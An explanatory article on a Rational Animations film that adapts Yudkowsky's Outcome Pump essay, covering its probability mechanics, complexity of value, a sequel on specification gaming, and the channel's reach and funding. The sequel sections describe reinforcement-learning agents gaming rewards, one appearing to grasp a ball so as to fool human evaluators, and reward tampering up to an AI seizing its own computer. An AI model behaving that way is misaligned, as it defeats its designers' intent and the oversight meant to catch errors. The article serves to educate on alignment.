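# Rational Animations' "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" and the Outcome Pump

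## The 2007 story: how the Outcome Pump works and what it argues

On 27 September 2023 the YouTube channel Rational Animations released *The hidden complexity of wishes*, a short animated film about a device that makes chosen outcomes happen. The film adapts an essay of the same name that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, published online in November 2007. Researchers would now call the essay's subject outer alignment, the problem of stating an objective that matches what people want. Inner alignment is the separate problem of getting a trained system to pursue the stated objective. The essay predates both terms, and its device is not an AI, as Yudkowsky stressed in a note of May 2024.

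### The story

A person in a wheelchair is outside a burning building. Their elderly mother is inside, and nobody is near enough to hear a call for help. The person is carrying an Outcome Pump in their pocket, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If someone connects the Pump to a coin, specifies heads and flips the coin, they will see heads. The Pump has no mind and doesn't take instructions in English.

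The Outcome Pump has 3D scanners and some pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, has the software match it, and extends the match to her whole body by selecting everything contiguous with it. The user then measures the goal by the mother's distance from the centre of the building, so that the further away she gets, the lower the chance of a reset. Distance is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for her safety, which is what the user wants. The user shouts "Get my mother out of the building!" for luck and presses Enter.

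For a moment nothing seems to happen. Then the gas main under the building explodes and throws the mother's shattered body high into the air, rapidly moving it away from the centre. The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button on its side for occasions like this one, but as the user starts to reach for it, a flaming beam falls from the sky and crushes them.

Yudkowsky then supposes that the user had ruled out explosions by giving a reset probability of nearly 1 to any outcome that scatters the building's materials over too large a volume. The building stays up, but the mother ends up outside it by falling from a second-storey window and breaking her neck.

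### The reset formula

The user enters a rule called the future function, which gives each possible outcome a reset probability, the chance that the Pump undoes that outcome and lets time run again. Yudkowsky describes this in words and with two numerical examples, but a formula is easy to derive.

Write q(o) for the natural probability of an outcome o, its chance in a single run of time, and r(o) for its reset probability. A run ends in o and escapes a reset with probability q(o)(1 − r(o)). The chance that a run ends in a reset, whatever happened in it, is R, the sum of q(x)r(x) over all outcomes x. For o to become final after exactly n resets, n runs must end in a reset and the next must end in o and escape one. If the runs are independent, that has probability Rⁿ × q(o)(1 − r(o)). Adding this up for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives a geometric series, whose sum is q(o)(1 − r(o)) / (1 − R).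 Since the natural probabilities add up to 1, the denominator 1 − R equals the sum of q(x)(1 − r(x)), and so:

**P(o) = q(o)(1 − r(o)) / Σ q(x)(1 − r(x))**

The odds between two outcomes therefore depend only on the ratio of their natural probabilities and the ratio of their chances of avoiding a reset.

The essay's coin example sets the reset probability at 99% for heads and 1% for tails. The chance of getting heads without a reset is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and for tails it is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, which gives Yudkowsky's odds of 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The other example is a machine that spits out money. Its owner wants as much as possible but doesn't know the most it can pay, so the reset probability has to keep falling as the sum rises. Yudkowsky suggests 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. A $10 outcome then avoids a reset one time in a hundred million and a $100 outcome one time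 in ten million, so the future function favours $100 over $10 by a factor of ten.

If those two sums were the only possible ones, and equally likely, time would run about 18 million times on average before a run ended without a reset. In the story, physicists hold that a future containing a reset is inconsistent and never happens, so nobody dies in the discarded runs. Yudkowsky stipulates that the Pump cannot violate the laws of physics, and that the time machine will break down first if a user asks for something too improbable. The formula gives the same limit if breakdown counts as another outcome, with a reset probability of zero, since a broken time machine resets nothing. Over millions of runs, even a one-in-a-million chance of breakdown per run would most likely leave the owner of the money machine with a broken Pump.

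### Would the Pump not produce the likeliest rescue?

Some readers have objected that the plot does not follow from the mechanism. The Pump only reweights what might have happened anyway, and firemen rescue people from burning buildings far more often than explosions throw people clear. So, they say, the Pump should be more likely to produce a rescue by a fireman.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rescue has a natural probability of 0.01 and an explosion that throws the mother clear has one of 0.000001. The rescue starts out 10,000 times likelier. If the future function weights the explosion ten times as heavily as the rescue, because the explosion carries her further, the rescue is still 1,000 times likelier. The explosion becomes likelier than the rescue only if the future function weights it more than 10,000 times as heavily. The table shows the tenfold case, with invented reset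 probabilities, and adds the outcome in which the mother stays inside.

| Outcome | Natural probability | Reset probability | Product q(1 − r) | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother stays inside | 0.989999 | 0.999999 | 0.00000099 | 0.1% |
| Rescue | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 99.8% |
| Explosion | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.1% |

The objection is correct if the future function slopes gently, and the story then describes a one-in-a-thousand accident. But Yudkowsky never says how steeply the reset probability falls with distance, and he introduces the future function as a way of getting an outcome as high on the scale as possible, which takes a steep slope. An owner who wants the money machine's rarest jackpot has to weight it by a factor larger than the odds against it, and a slope that steep applied to distance would make explosions more likely too. With a million-fold weighting,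 the explosion is 100 times likelier than the rescue. To set the slope safely, the user would need a fair idea of how likely every disastrous way out of the building is, including ways the user has not thought of.

People would use an Outcome Pump mainly when the outcome they want is unlikely. If firemen were already on the stairs, the user wouldn't need it. If the natural probability of a rescue is one in ten million and that of the explosion is one in a million, the explosion is ten times likelier even before the future function favours it.

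Gentle slopes can also produce bad outcomes, but through ordinary events. Under the flattest rule available, the Pump resets everything unless the mother ends up outside. The ways she might leave the building then occur in their natural proportions, and the most common may well be that a rescue worker carries out her body after the fire has burned down. If that has a natural probability of 0.9 and a live rescue has a probability of 0.01, she survives about one time in 91. A time limit would exclude this outcome but not a fall from a window. Such a fall is not far-fetched in a real fire, so it is better evidence for Yudkowsky's conclusion than the gas main explosion.

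The essay does not specify where the natural probabilities come from. In a deterministic world, a rewound run would repeat itself, so the Pump needs some source of chance. If that source is quantum randomness acting over a few minutes, a stray spark might be more likely than a fireman changing his route, and the invented 0.01 is far too high. Yudkowsky also jokes that a powerful enough Pump might have aliens turn up at the right moment, which requires coincidences that began long before the fire. The physics is fictional, so there is little point in analyzing it much further.

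The same formula explains the Regret Button. The Pump automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to every outcome in which the user presses the button, which is why the user can never remember pressing it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after an explosion the user would press the button 999 times in 1,000, and would be killed by a falling beam first in the remaining case. If only one press in a billion isn't followed by a reset, then "explosion and press" has a relative weight of about 0.000000001 and "explosion and falling beam" has a weight of 0.001. A user who sees the building explode is therefore about a million times more likely to be killed by the beam than to press the button.

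The button still helps somewhat. In this example it removes 99.9% of the explosion's weight, so the future function would have to favour an explosion about ten million-fold, rather than 10,000-fold, for it to overtake a rescue that nobody regrets. But the button cannot prevent disasters that leave the user dead, unconscious or misinformed, and these make up a larger share of the remaining explosions as the pressure towards distance grows.

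### From patches to a whole morality

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the fact that people do not even consider plans to which they assign extreme negative values. Someone the user asked for help might run in or pretend not to hear, but would never think of blowing up the building. A wish to have one's mother out of the building therefore seems far less risky than it is.

He says some early evolutionary biologists made the same mistake, considering only the solutions they would have used themselves. They held that if natural selection favoured groups with small populations, individuals would evolve to restrain their own breeding. When experimenters enforced such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. This is obvious in hindsight, since cannibals outbreed individuals who restrain their breeding.

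Forbidding the bad outcome, the natural response, closes one path and leaves the others open, as the window example shows. Yudkowsky drafts a mock wish that defines the mother by her genes and then excludes exploding the building, crumbling its walls so that it no longer has boundaries, and waiting until she is dead to bring her out. He borrows the form from the Open-Source Wish Project, an attempt to word wishes without loopholes, whose wish for immortality specifies healing rates and a maximum number of consecutive days of illness.

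The patches never run out because each one records a single judgement and leaves out the ability that produced it. The user knows that blowing up a burning building with their mother inside is a bad idea because they foresee her death and reject whatever leads to it, not because their brain stores a sentence saying so. To cover every path with patches, the wish would have to become a giant lookup table of the user's verdicts on all possible futures, which is no more feasible than programming a chess computer by storing a move for every position.

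A list of forbidden events would not be enough either, because the user's preferences come in degrees. A rescue with terrible burns is worse than one without. A giant purple monster that seizes the mother and traumatises her is worse than a fireman, though much better than leaving her to burn. Losing the family dog is acceptable, but still a loss. The user would also have to decide whether to accept the death of a convicted murderer, the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue, or a rescue that gives her eighteen months before a terminal illness kills her. A later retelling, *Value is Complex and Fragile*, adds a case in which the wish requires the mother to be sitting comfortably beside the user within ten minutes, with no physical or mental damage. Thirteen firemen rush in at once. One brings her out, and the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries, because the wish, though thorough about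 the mother, did not mention firemen.

Yudkowsky concludes that there is no safe wish "smaller than an entire human morality". He divides genies into three kinds. Some are too weak or stupid to matter much. Some are powerful and share all the wisher's criteria for judgement, so the wisher can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", or say nothing and let them act. No wish is safe with any other powerful genie, and Yudkowsky puts the Outcome Pump in this group. More power makes matters worse, because a nuclear explosion would move the mother farther away than a gas main explosion, and throwing her out of the Solar System would move her farther still.

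The Pump can cause terrible outcomes without malice, although a common complaint is that the argument needs a malicious genie. The Open-Source Wish Project did assume a genie that twists every wish into a horror if the wording permits it. But the Pump has no intentions, and its reset formula has no term for how bad an outcome is. The mother dies because the future function did not include her survival either. The complaint is partly right, because a malicious genie will find a loophole however improbable it is, whereas the Pump will reach it only if the loophole is likely enough or the future function favours it enough. "No wish is safe" is therefore too strong as a description of the Pump, since wishing for heads on a coin, at modest odds, is safe. The claim is most plausible for ambitious wishes about a complicated world, which are the ones people would want to make.

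### Complexity of value

The argument so far has a gap, because a long list of patches does not prove that the rule behind them is long. Yudkowsky himself compares the endless patches to trying to teach a computer arithmetic one fact at a time: fifteen plus fifteen is thirty, fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one. That list never ends either, but a very short program for addition replaces all of it. Perhaps some short principle likewise generates all of the user's judgements, and the wish need only contain that principle.

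The relevant measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest full description of something, usually written as a computer program. As Szabo explains in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, the digits of pi look random and go on forever, yet a short program produces them, while a truly random string has no description much shorter than itself. Yudkowsky grants that human judgements have finite complexity, because brains are finite. But he claims that this complexity is large, and that what people value does not reduce to happiness or reproductive fitness. This thesis is called complexity of value, and in the 2007 essay he asserts it more than he argues for it.

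Yudkowsky's later reference article *Complexity of value* supplies some of the missing support. He cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. He argues that the list can't be shortened by treating freedom, for example, as just a means to happiness, because a powerful device that aimed only at happiness would have better means available, such as a large number of brains set to maximum pleasure, and would not need freedom. He also argues that any given proposal to reduce value to one principle probably fails, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long ones. For example, fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes.

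The first of these arguments is better. The second is about strings picked at random, but human values came from evolution and culture, and that history may have a compact description. Yudkowsky concedes a version of this. A fairly simple program might, in principle, pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until something like humanity appeared. He excludes it because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing and would create and discard billions of intelligent species. The thesis is therefore that there is no short specification that anyone could find and acceptably use, which is a weaker claim than one about Kolmogorov complexity alone.

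The argument that wishes are dangerous requires value to be fragile as well as complex, meaning that leaving out a small part of what matters can lose most or all of the value. If leaving out a twentieth of what matters lost only a twentieth of the value, a rough wish would be good enough. *Complexity of value*, a short entry on the LessWrong forum, compares this to dialling a friend's ten-digit phone number, where getting nine digits right does not reach someone 90% similar to the friend. Yudkowsky gives the example of a specification that keeps 950 of its 1,000 bytes but achieves nothing of value, because the missing part required that somebody be conscious to enjoy the result.

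How fragile value is in this sense depends on how strongly the device optimizes. The future function in the table above left out the mother's health, but it still produced a rescue 99.8% of the time because a gentle slope leaves whatever the user forgot to mention at roughly its natural odds. A steep slope worsens those odds in order to move her a few metres farther.

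## The 2023 video and its sequel

Rational Animations made *The hidden complexity of wishes* to open a series on outer alignment. The channel planned for later films to explain how the problem in the story also affects machine learning systems and how it could end in catastrophe.

### The channel and its earlier adaptations

The channel's main scriptwriter, who uses the forum name "Writer", started it in February 2021 with a girlfriend who did the animation. *Introducing Rational Animations* (Writer, 2021) explains that the two wanted to make high-quality animated videos about rationality and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. The YouTube page was older and still held videos from Writer's adolescence, including one of an artificial neuron built in the game Minecraft. The first three animated films, which Writer regarded as trials, were about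 Bitcoin, the halo effect and the planning fallacy. Writer narrated them but already planned to hand the narration to someone else and to animate LessWrong articles, perhaps including some of the site's best "historic" posts.

By 2023 a much larger team was making the films. *The Goddess of Everything Else*, adapted from a story by Scott Alexander, came out that year, two months before *The hidden complexity of wishes*. Its credits list an animation director, Evan Streb, three production managers and more than a dozen artists. Robert Miles, who also makes his own videos about AI safety, narrated that film and the sequel to *The hidden complexity of wishes*. His voice became familiar enough that one viewer, electroswing, suggested in *electroswing's Shortform* that the older films Miles had not narrated be hidden or remade.

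The channel had already animated three of Yudkowsky's pieces. *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* reads the original text word for word and is about the orthogonality thesis, roughly the claim that an agent of any intelligence can have almost any goal. *The Power of Intelligence* also keeps the original text and is about how much intelligence can do. *The Parable of the Dagger*, from July 2023, drops words such as "replied" and "said" and adds a short scene at the end.

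In a comment pinned under *The Power of Intelligence*, Writer connected the arguments of the first two films. If a powerful AI need not share human values, and intelligence is as powerful as the second film claims, people have reason to worry about what such an AI would do. *The hidden complexity of wishes* explains why it is hard for designers to address this worry by giving the AI the right goals.

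Writer used to pick subjects with a big spreadsheet of guesses about each film's impact and popularity. For other people's work, it also included guesses about how easy the work would be to adapt. Around the time of "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", the channel was also drawing up a list of AI safety topics to prioritize, partly because Writer had noticed that some topics build on each other.

### What the film kept and what it added

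The film keeps the plot and the main argument. Miles recaps both in the sequel and adds that the wish is very hard to make safe without "a way of specifying the entirety of your values", a close paraphrase of Yudkowsky's conclusion.

Writer changed the text in some places, with Yudkowsky's approval, mainly because the original refers to other articles. Yudkowsky wrote the essay for people following a long series of linked posts. He opens the group-selection example with "Consider again" and says the endless patches "should remind you of" the arithmetic parable. The mock wish also relies on the Open-Source Wish Project, which few YouTube viewers would know.

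Writer gave the reason for the changes but didn't list them. Cutting any of these three passages would leave the plot intact, but cutting the first would weaken the argument most. The group-selection experiments are the essay's only real-life evidence that people overlook solutions they find repugnant. The arithmetic parable is easier to do without, since it also suggests that a short rule might replace all the patches.

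Writer later named the film one of three favourites for its animation, along with *The Goddess of Everything Else* and *The Power of Intelligence*.

The film's largest addition concerns AI, which plays no part in the 2007 story. According to a catalogue entry, the film's two messages are that specifying human values to a powerful optimizer is far harder than it seems, and that humanity currently has no idea how to make AIs follow complex goals that track those values. Yudkowsky argued for the first in 2007. The second is broader because it covers both inner and outer alignment.

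The story is evidence only about outer alignment, because the Outcome Pump applies its future function exactly. The story doesn't depict a machine that is given a good objective but ends up pursuing a different one.

Writer had already raised that other problem in the comment under *The Power of Intelligence*. Writer thought that, given the state of research, even "maximize paperclips" was too difficult to program reliably into an AI, and that a paperclip company that built a superintelligence would probably get an alien mind with unpredictable goals. If so, the complexity of human values is not the only obstacle, and perhaps not the first. Designers who cannot make an AI maximize paperclips would also fail to make it pursue human values, even if someone found a one-line description of them.

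### Specification gaming

After films on extreme poverty and mind uploading, the series continued on 1 December with Rational Animations' *Specification gaming* (2023). Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the result its author intended. Miles gives the everyday example of an exam, which is meant to measure understanding, though students can pass by cheating or cramming. Another example is the film's own view count, which the channel could raise by paying a bot farm without teaching anyone anything.

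Miles lists several other names for the phenomenon, including reward misspecification, reward hacking, outer misalignment and Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. These terms differ slightly in meaning. Misspecification is a fault in the objective, and gaming is behaviour that exploits it, so the fault can exist for a long time without the behaviour. The user's future function was already wrong when they pressed Enter, but if its slope had been gentle enough, a fireman would probably have rescued the mother anyway, and the user might never have noticed the mistake.

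The film's two experiments come from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article by researchers at DeepMind, the predecessor of Google DeepMind. The article drew on a collection of around 60 such cases. Both experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment, a reward function scores the results, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Miles calls such agents "less powerful outcome pumps, or little genies". The comparison is reasonable as far as the scoring goes, since the reward function plays much the same role as the future function.

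### The block

In the first experiment, which Popov and colleagues published in 2017, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. In the film's account, the researchers rewarded the agent according to the height of the red block's bottom face when the agent was not touching the block. If that face is one block's height above the table, the red block ought to be sitting on the blue one. But the agent flipped the red block over, which put its bottom face on top.

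This matches the part of the story in which the user measures the mother's distance from the building as a proxy for her safety. Height is likewise a proxy for stacking, and in both cases the proxy increases without the intended result.

The match is looser in how the measure works. The Pump's user scores distance on a scale, so a mother thrown 200 metres scores higher than one who walks out of the front door. The block agent received a fixed bonus, intended to encourage it to grasp the block, once the bottom face was above 3 centimetres. Extra height added nothing to the bonus, which explains why the agent did not place the upturned block on the blue one. Doing so would have raised the bottom face higher but was more difficult.

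The experiment resembles the Pump with a flat rule, which favors the most likely way of passing the test. As an invented example, suppose an untrained arm flips the block over once in 100 attempts and lifts it properly once in 10,000. Early in training, the agent then earns 100 bonuses for flips for every bonus for a lift. The algorithm reinforces flipping, so flips become more common, and the agent may rarely receive the reward for proper stacking. This can happen without an extreme optimizer, as long as the wrong solution is easier to find.

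Giving bonuses for intermediate steps, known as reward shaping, makes long tasks easier to learn but often opens loopholes of this sort. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that steered a boat in the racing game Coast Runners and earned a bonus for hitting green blocks along the course. It circled through the same blocks repeatedly and did not finish the race. The known remedy is to make the bonus "potential-based". In its simplest form, the designer assigns every state s a progress score Φ(s) and gives the agent a bonus of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to the next state s′. A boat that returns to its starting state then earns a total bonus of zero, because the increases and decreases in its progress score cancel out.

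The block task is also a poor illustration of Yudkowsky's larger claim that a wish always needs another patch. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding two conditions to the specification: the top face must be above the bottom face, and the red block's bottom face must line up with the blue block's top face. A designer can easily forget one of these, but the list is short. Miles himself calls the block task a version of the thought experiment that is "much simpler to solve". The task shows that proxies fail, but not that human values are complex. Those values would matter if the arm were working in a kitchen with a child in reach, but hardly any of them bear on where a simulated block ends up.

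The same article has an example closer to the exploding gas main, but the film leaves it out. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics. The designer had never thought of this possibility, just as the user of the Pump never thinks of the gas main. Krakovna and colleagues expect the same with real systems. For example, someone who builds a traffic optimizer might assume, without ever writing it down, that the routing software has no security holes.

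### The ball

If designers can't write down everything they want, they could let people judge the results, since success is often easier to recognise than to define. In a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, human evaluators gave feedback on an agent's behaviour, a reward model learned to predict their preferences, and the agent trained on the model's scores. One agent was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated hand, but it learned to hold the hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators.

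Miles presents this as a second leaky proxy. The researchers wanted the agent to grasp the ball, but it earned reward for appearing to an evaluator to have done so. The nearest equivalent in the story is the Emergency Regret Button, which also relies on a person to recognise a bad outcome. If the Pump had produced a convincing double of the mother on the pavement, the user would have had no reason to press the button.

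The film describes the agent as having "learned to fool the humans", which suggests more than the experiment shows. The agent didn't need to know that anyone was watching. Some hand positions happened to look like grasps from one camera angle, evaluators approved of them, and training made them more common. As with the block, the agent learned what was easier. Miles makes the same point when he says that an agent will fool the evaluator if that is simpler to learn than the task.

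The Pump's failure is also harder to correct, because its user gets one attempt and dies seconds after seeing the result. Researchers who spot a misplaced hand can add a camera or give more feedback, and Krakovna and colleagues note that additional feedback can correct an agent that exploits errors in the reward model. But someone has to notice the error first, and this agent's evaluators had missed it.

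A more capable agent might interfere with how it is judged. Krakovna and colleagues call this reward tampering. Their examples range from a traffic system that nudges users towards easily reached destinations to an advanced AI that takes over its own computer and sets its reward to a high value. The Pump never rewrites its future function, and the closest it comes to doing so is breaking down.

### More capable agents, and the rest of the series

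Neither experiment hurt anyone, but the film's warning depends on what happens as agents improve. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and settle for something close to what the designer meant, while a very good one finds the loophole. This applies Yudkowsky's point about the nuclear weapon to software. But ingenuity is only harmful if the objective is wrong. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, its Move 37 astonished human experts but did no harm, because winning the game was exactly what its designers wanted. People can state the objective of Go completely, which is rare outside games.

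Miles moves from these cases to medicine, recommender systems and the stock market, and then to AI at least as capable as humans and free to act in the world. Miles warns that if the core objective of such a system is even slightly wrong, its behaviour may be deadly. This repeats the fragility claim. The flipped blocks are little evidence for it, because they show only that small errors in an objective can make a system fail at its task, not that such errors would endanger a civilization.

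On 14 January 2025, Writer posted a film in the series about the other half of the problem, goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Its main example is an agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun. The researchers wanted the agent to collect a coin and rewarded it for doing so, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before but ignored the coin and ran to the right. An Outcome Pump with the same objective would have delivered the coin wherever it was.

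## Reach and reception, 2023 to 2026

Rational Animations made its outer alignment series for a wide audience, so viewership is an obvious way to judge *The hidden complexity of wishes*. YouTube shows a running view count for each film, but nobody seems to have published a dated count for this one. Statistics sites do publish totals for the whole channel.

### Views and subscribers

vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) put the channel at 351,000 subscribers and 22,944,470 views on 21 April 2025. OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis* gives about 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views for 17 August 2026. But 5.5 million of those views belong to a single video of Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. It has nothing to do with wishes or with AI.

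Excluding that video, the channel's other 117 uploads average about 245,000 views each. If the wish film is about as popular as the rest, it has perhaps a quarter of a million views. That is only a guess, since view counts vary a lot across the channel's films, and two recent ones had 456,000 and 659,000.

The channel gained about 23,000 views a day between the two dates, up from about 9,700 a day in the weeks before the first. It's unclear how much of this growth went to full-length films. The number of uploads rose from 46 to 118, far more than the channel could have added at its slow pace of film-making, and OutlierKit attributes 27% of all views to Shorts, YouTube's format for brief clips. However, OutlierKit generated its analysis with AI, and elsewhere in it describes the channel as having no short-form content.

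Older films still attract viewers. vidIQ recorded about 281,000 new views for the channel between 23 March and 21 April 2025. Writer announced no new film on LessWrong between 8 February and 2 May, so most of those views must have gone to older films, and some presumably to the wish film, which was then a year and a half old.

### Forum scores and reactions

Writer's announcement of the film on LessWrong, where readers vote posts up or down, had 33 points and no comments in March 2026. The score was the median for the twenty latest posts on Writer's page, which ranged from 10 to 144. On the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, Writer's announcement had 7 points and no comments in April 2025. Only one of the twenty latest posts there had a lower score, while *The Goddess of Everything Else* had 64.

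The lack of comments means little, since twelve of the twenty LessWrong posts had none. The low scores are harder to interpret, partly because the film was made for newcomers rather than the LessWrong readers who voted. The essay had been available to those readers for almost sixteen years, and they may have seen no reason to vote on a link to an adaptation of it. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the highest-scoring of the twenty posts, at 144 points, announced *That Alien Message*, which also adapts an old Yudkowsky essay.

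Other reactions to the film are scarce. Writer, one of its makers, chose it as one of the channel's three best-animated films, but there seem to be no published reviews. The sequel, *Specification gaming*, summarizes the Outcome Pump story and is among the resources in *Unit 1* of a BlueDot Impact course on AI safety.

One viewer, commenting on the channel as a whole, wrote on the EA Forum in 2025 that they loved Rational Animations and showed its films to groups of friends, but were "gobsmacked" that it had spent over $4 million.

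### The grants

Advertising pays for very little of Rational Animations' work. vidIQ estimated the channel's income in April 2025 at $454 to $1,400 a month, and OutlierKit later estimated $70 to $228. Both estimates are rough, but neither amount would support an international team of about 40 people.

The channel's largest known funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose causes include global health and catastrophic risks. It gave the channel $285,000 in November 2021 and recommended another $1 million for animation costs in May 2023, four months before the wish film came out.

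Public records give two amounts for a third grant, from February 2024. In May 2024 Open Philanthropy listed it as €2,740,000 over two years, or about $2,980,355. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists it in *Rational Animations* (2024) as €1,370,000, or about $1,495,355. That record notes a change to the amount in January 2025, so the lower figure is the current one.

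The new amount is exactly half the old one in euros. The reduction in dollars is exactly $1,485,000, which looks more like a forecast for a future payment than a converted sum. Open Philanthropy may have planned two equal yearly payments and dropped the second, though Good Ventures gives no reason for the change. With the lower figure, the three grants total $2,780,355.

### What a dollar bought

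In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), compared the cost-effectiveness of YouTube channels about AI safety. GiveWell is an organisation that ranks charities, mostly in global health, by how much good they do per dollar. Abramovitch wanted a similar unit for AI safety and began with videos because their audiences are the easiest to measure. The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

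**Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm**

Dividing this by a channel's costs gives its score. Abramovitch subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from the costs and added the value of unpaid work, since a creator who works for free could be earning money elsewhere.

Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person in the world counts as 1, and people with more influence, money or relevant talent count for more. Qf is the fidelity of the message, or how well a video gets an important point across compared with the average video on Robert Miles's channel. A video has a Qf of 0.25 if someone would trade four minutes of it for one minute of Miles's average video. Qm measures how closely the message matches the one the evaluator most wants to spread, on a scale from −1 to 1.

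Abramovitch first estimated Rational Animations' costs from public grants of $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, adding about 10% for donors not on record. The channel then confirmed a higher total of $4,395,132, or about $96,000 for each of the 46 videos it had in April 2025. The 2023 films probably cost more than this average, because the 46 include early work by two people.

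The confirmed total also supports the lower figure for the 2024 grant. With the higher figure, the Open Philanthropy and FTX grants alone would come to about $4.67 million.

The audience figures are less reliable. Abramovitch used a script to collect the views and length of every video on the channel, and assumed that people watched 33% of each video on average, a figure based on conversations with creators. Rational Animations ranked eighth.

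A rough calculation shows why. One commenter calculated from Abramovitch's data that the channel got about five views per dollar. If the videos average 11.4 minutes and viewers watch a third of each, a dollar buys roughly 20 viewer-minutes before any weighting. Abramovitch estimated that paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about half as many. Rational Animations received a Qa of 4, and Abramovitch said that every channel except Miles's had a Qf below 0.5. Even with the maximum Qm of 1, the channel would get a few dozen quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with 150 to 300 for the best channels.

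Even this may be too generous. At five views per dollar, $4.4 million of spending comes to about 22 million views, close to the whole channel's total at the time. The count therefore seems to include the Game of Life video, which would account for around a quarter of those views.

### The dispute over the weights

Michael Trazzi, who runs two of the other channels in the comparison, objected in the comments to the ranking. Trazzi was surprised that Rational Animations ranked eighth when it had the most views and, in Trazzi's opinion, production as good as any on the list. Trazzi mainly disputed Qa, which was 12 for Miles and 4 for Rational Animations. Trazzi argued that people in AI safety think of Miles first because he was the earliest YouTuber on the subject and shows his face in his videos, and that this doesn't justify a threefold difference.

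Abramovitch replied that Rational Animations ranks low mainly because it had spent more than all the other channels combined. It also ranked eighth in viewer-minutes per dollar, before any weights were applied. This is a good answer to the claim that the weights caused the low ranking, but it doesn't settle whether the weights are right. A Qa of 12 would triple the channel's score, perhaps bringing it near the lower end of the range for the best channels.

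Abramovitch supported Miles's weight by asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch had run into about 46 of the 50 at social venues in San Francisco, and accepted that this biased the sample.

As Trazzi pointed out, the survey also doesn't establish that most of Miles's viewers are potential AI safety researchers, even if all potential researchers know him. Abramovitch had a better argument, based on where the viewers come from. Many found Miles through Computerphile, a computing channel whose audience Abramovitch described as largely young people interested in science and technology.

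The right weight depends on what the videos are for. A donor who wants more researchers has reason to value a computer science student more than other viewers. If the videos are meant to teach the general public why goals are hard to specify, the student should count for little more than anyone else, and the gap between 4 and 12 mostly disappears. Abramovitch called the weights subjective and invited readers to use their own.

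Other commenters questioned the use of minutes. The hundredth minute someone spends on a subject is probably worth less than the first, so multiplying by length favours long videos. One commenter ranked ten channels by views per dollar and by two combinations of views and minutes. Rational Animations came ninth in all three rankings, so its low position does not depend on the choice between views and minutes.

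The input data could be badly wrong, though. Miles replied that the study had overestimated his funding by a factor of 3.3 and left out his Computerphile videos, and that correcting both would make him 12 to 15 times more cost-effective than it showed. Part of the gap is a disagreement over method, since Abramovitch meant the cost figure to include the value of Miles's unpaid time. Rational Animations confirmed its own costs, so those are unlikely to be that far off, but its watch time was still an estimate.

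The study also measures average cost, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar would buy. Another commenter noted that a film's cost comes all at once, while its views can build up for years. This point somewhat favours Rational Animations, because many people still watch its older videos. Abramovitch did not think the results should cause large shifts in funding.

### Watching and understanding

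Neither the view counts nor the study's scores show whether anyone understood the films or changed their mind. One commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a charity hands out, rather than the malaria cases it prevents.

An average watch rate doesn't show how much of a video each viewer watched. A rate of 33% could mean that a third of viewers watched the whole video and the rest left at once, or that everyone left a third of the way through. The difference matters for the wish film because the explosion comes early and the argument comes after it. Viewers who left in between would have seen only a dark joke about a careless wish, but their time would still count toward the total viewer-minutes.

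Popularity is also a poor guide to what viewers do afterwards. In May 2025 Rational Animations released a film made with ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk. A commenter who had spoken to ControlAI's staff reported that it prompted fewer emails to elected representatives than a video by a much smaller channel, Siliconversations. According to the commenter, that video led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. The commenter attributed the difference to the smaller channel devoting its whole video to asking for emails. "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" has a different purpose, so the number of emails would be a bad test of it.

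A survey would be better. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such risks, described asking people whether they see AI as an existential risk after reading an article or watching a video. On average, 22% had changed their minds and stayed persuaded. The organisation has used this method for some YouTube videos, but nobody seems to have published such a survey for *The hidden complexity of wishes*.

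Even that question would leave out much of what the film is about, since a viewer could come away more worried about AI without having followed the argument. It would be more direct to ask viewers whether the wish would have been safe if the user had ruled out explosions. Anyone who answers yes has missed Yudkowsky's point, even if they remember the gas main explosion.

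## What the story shows about AI that understands requests

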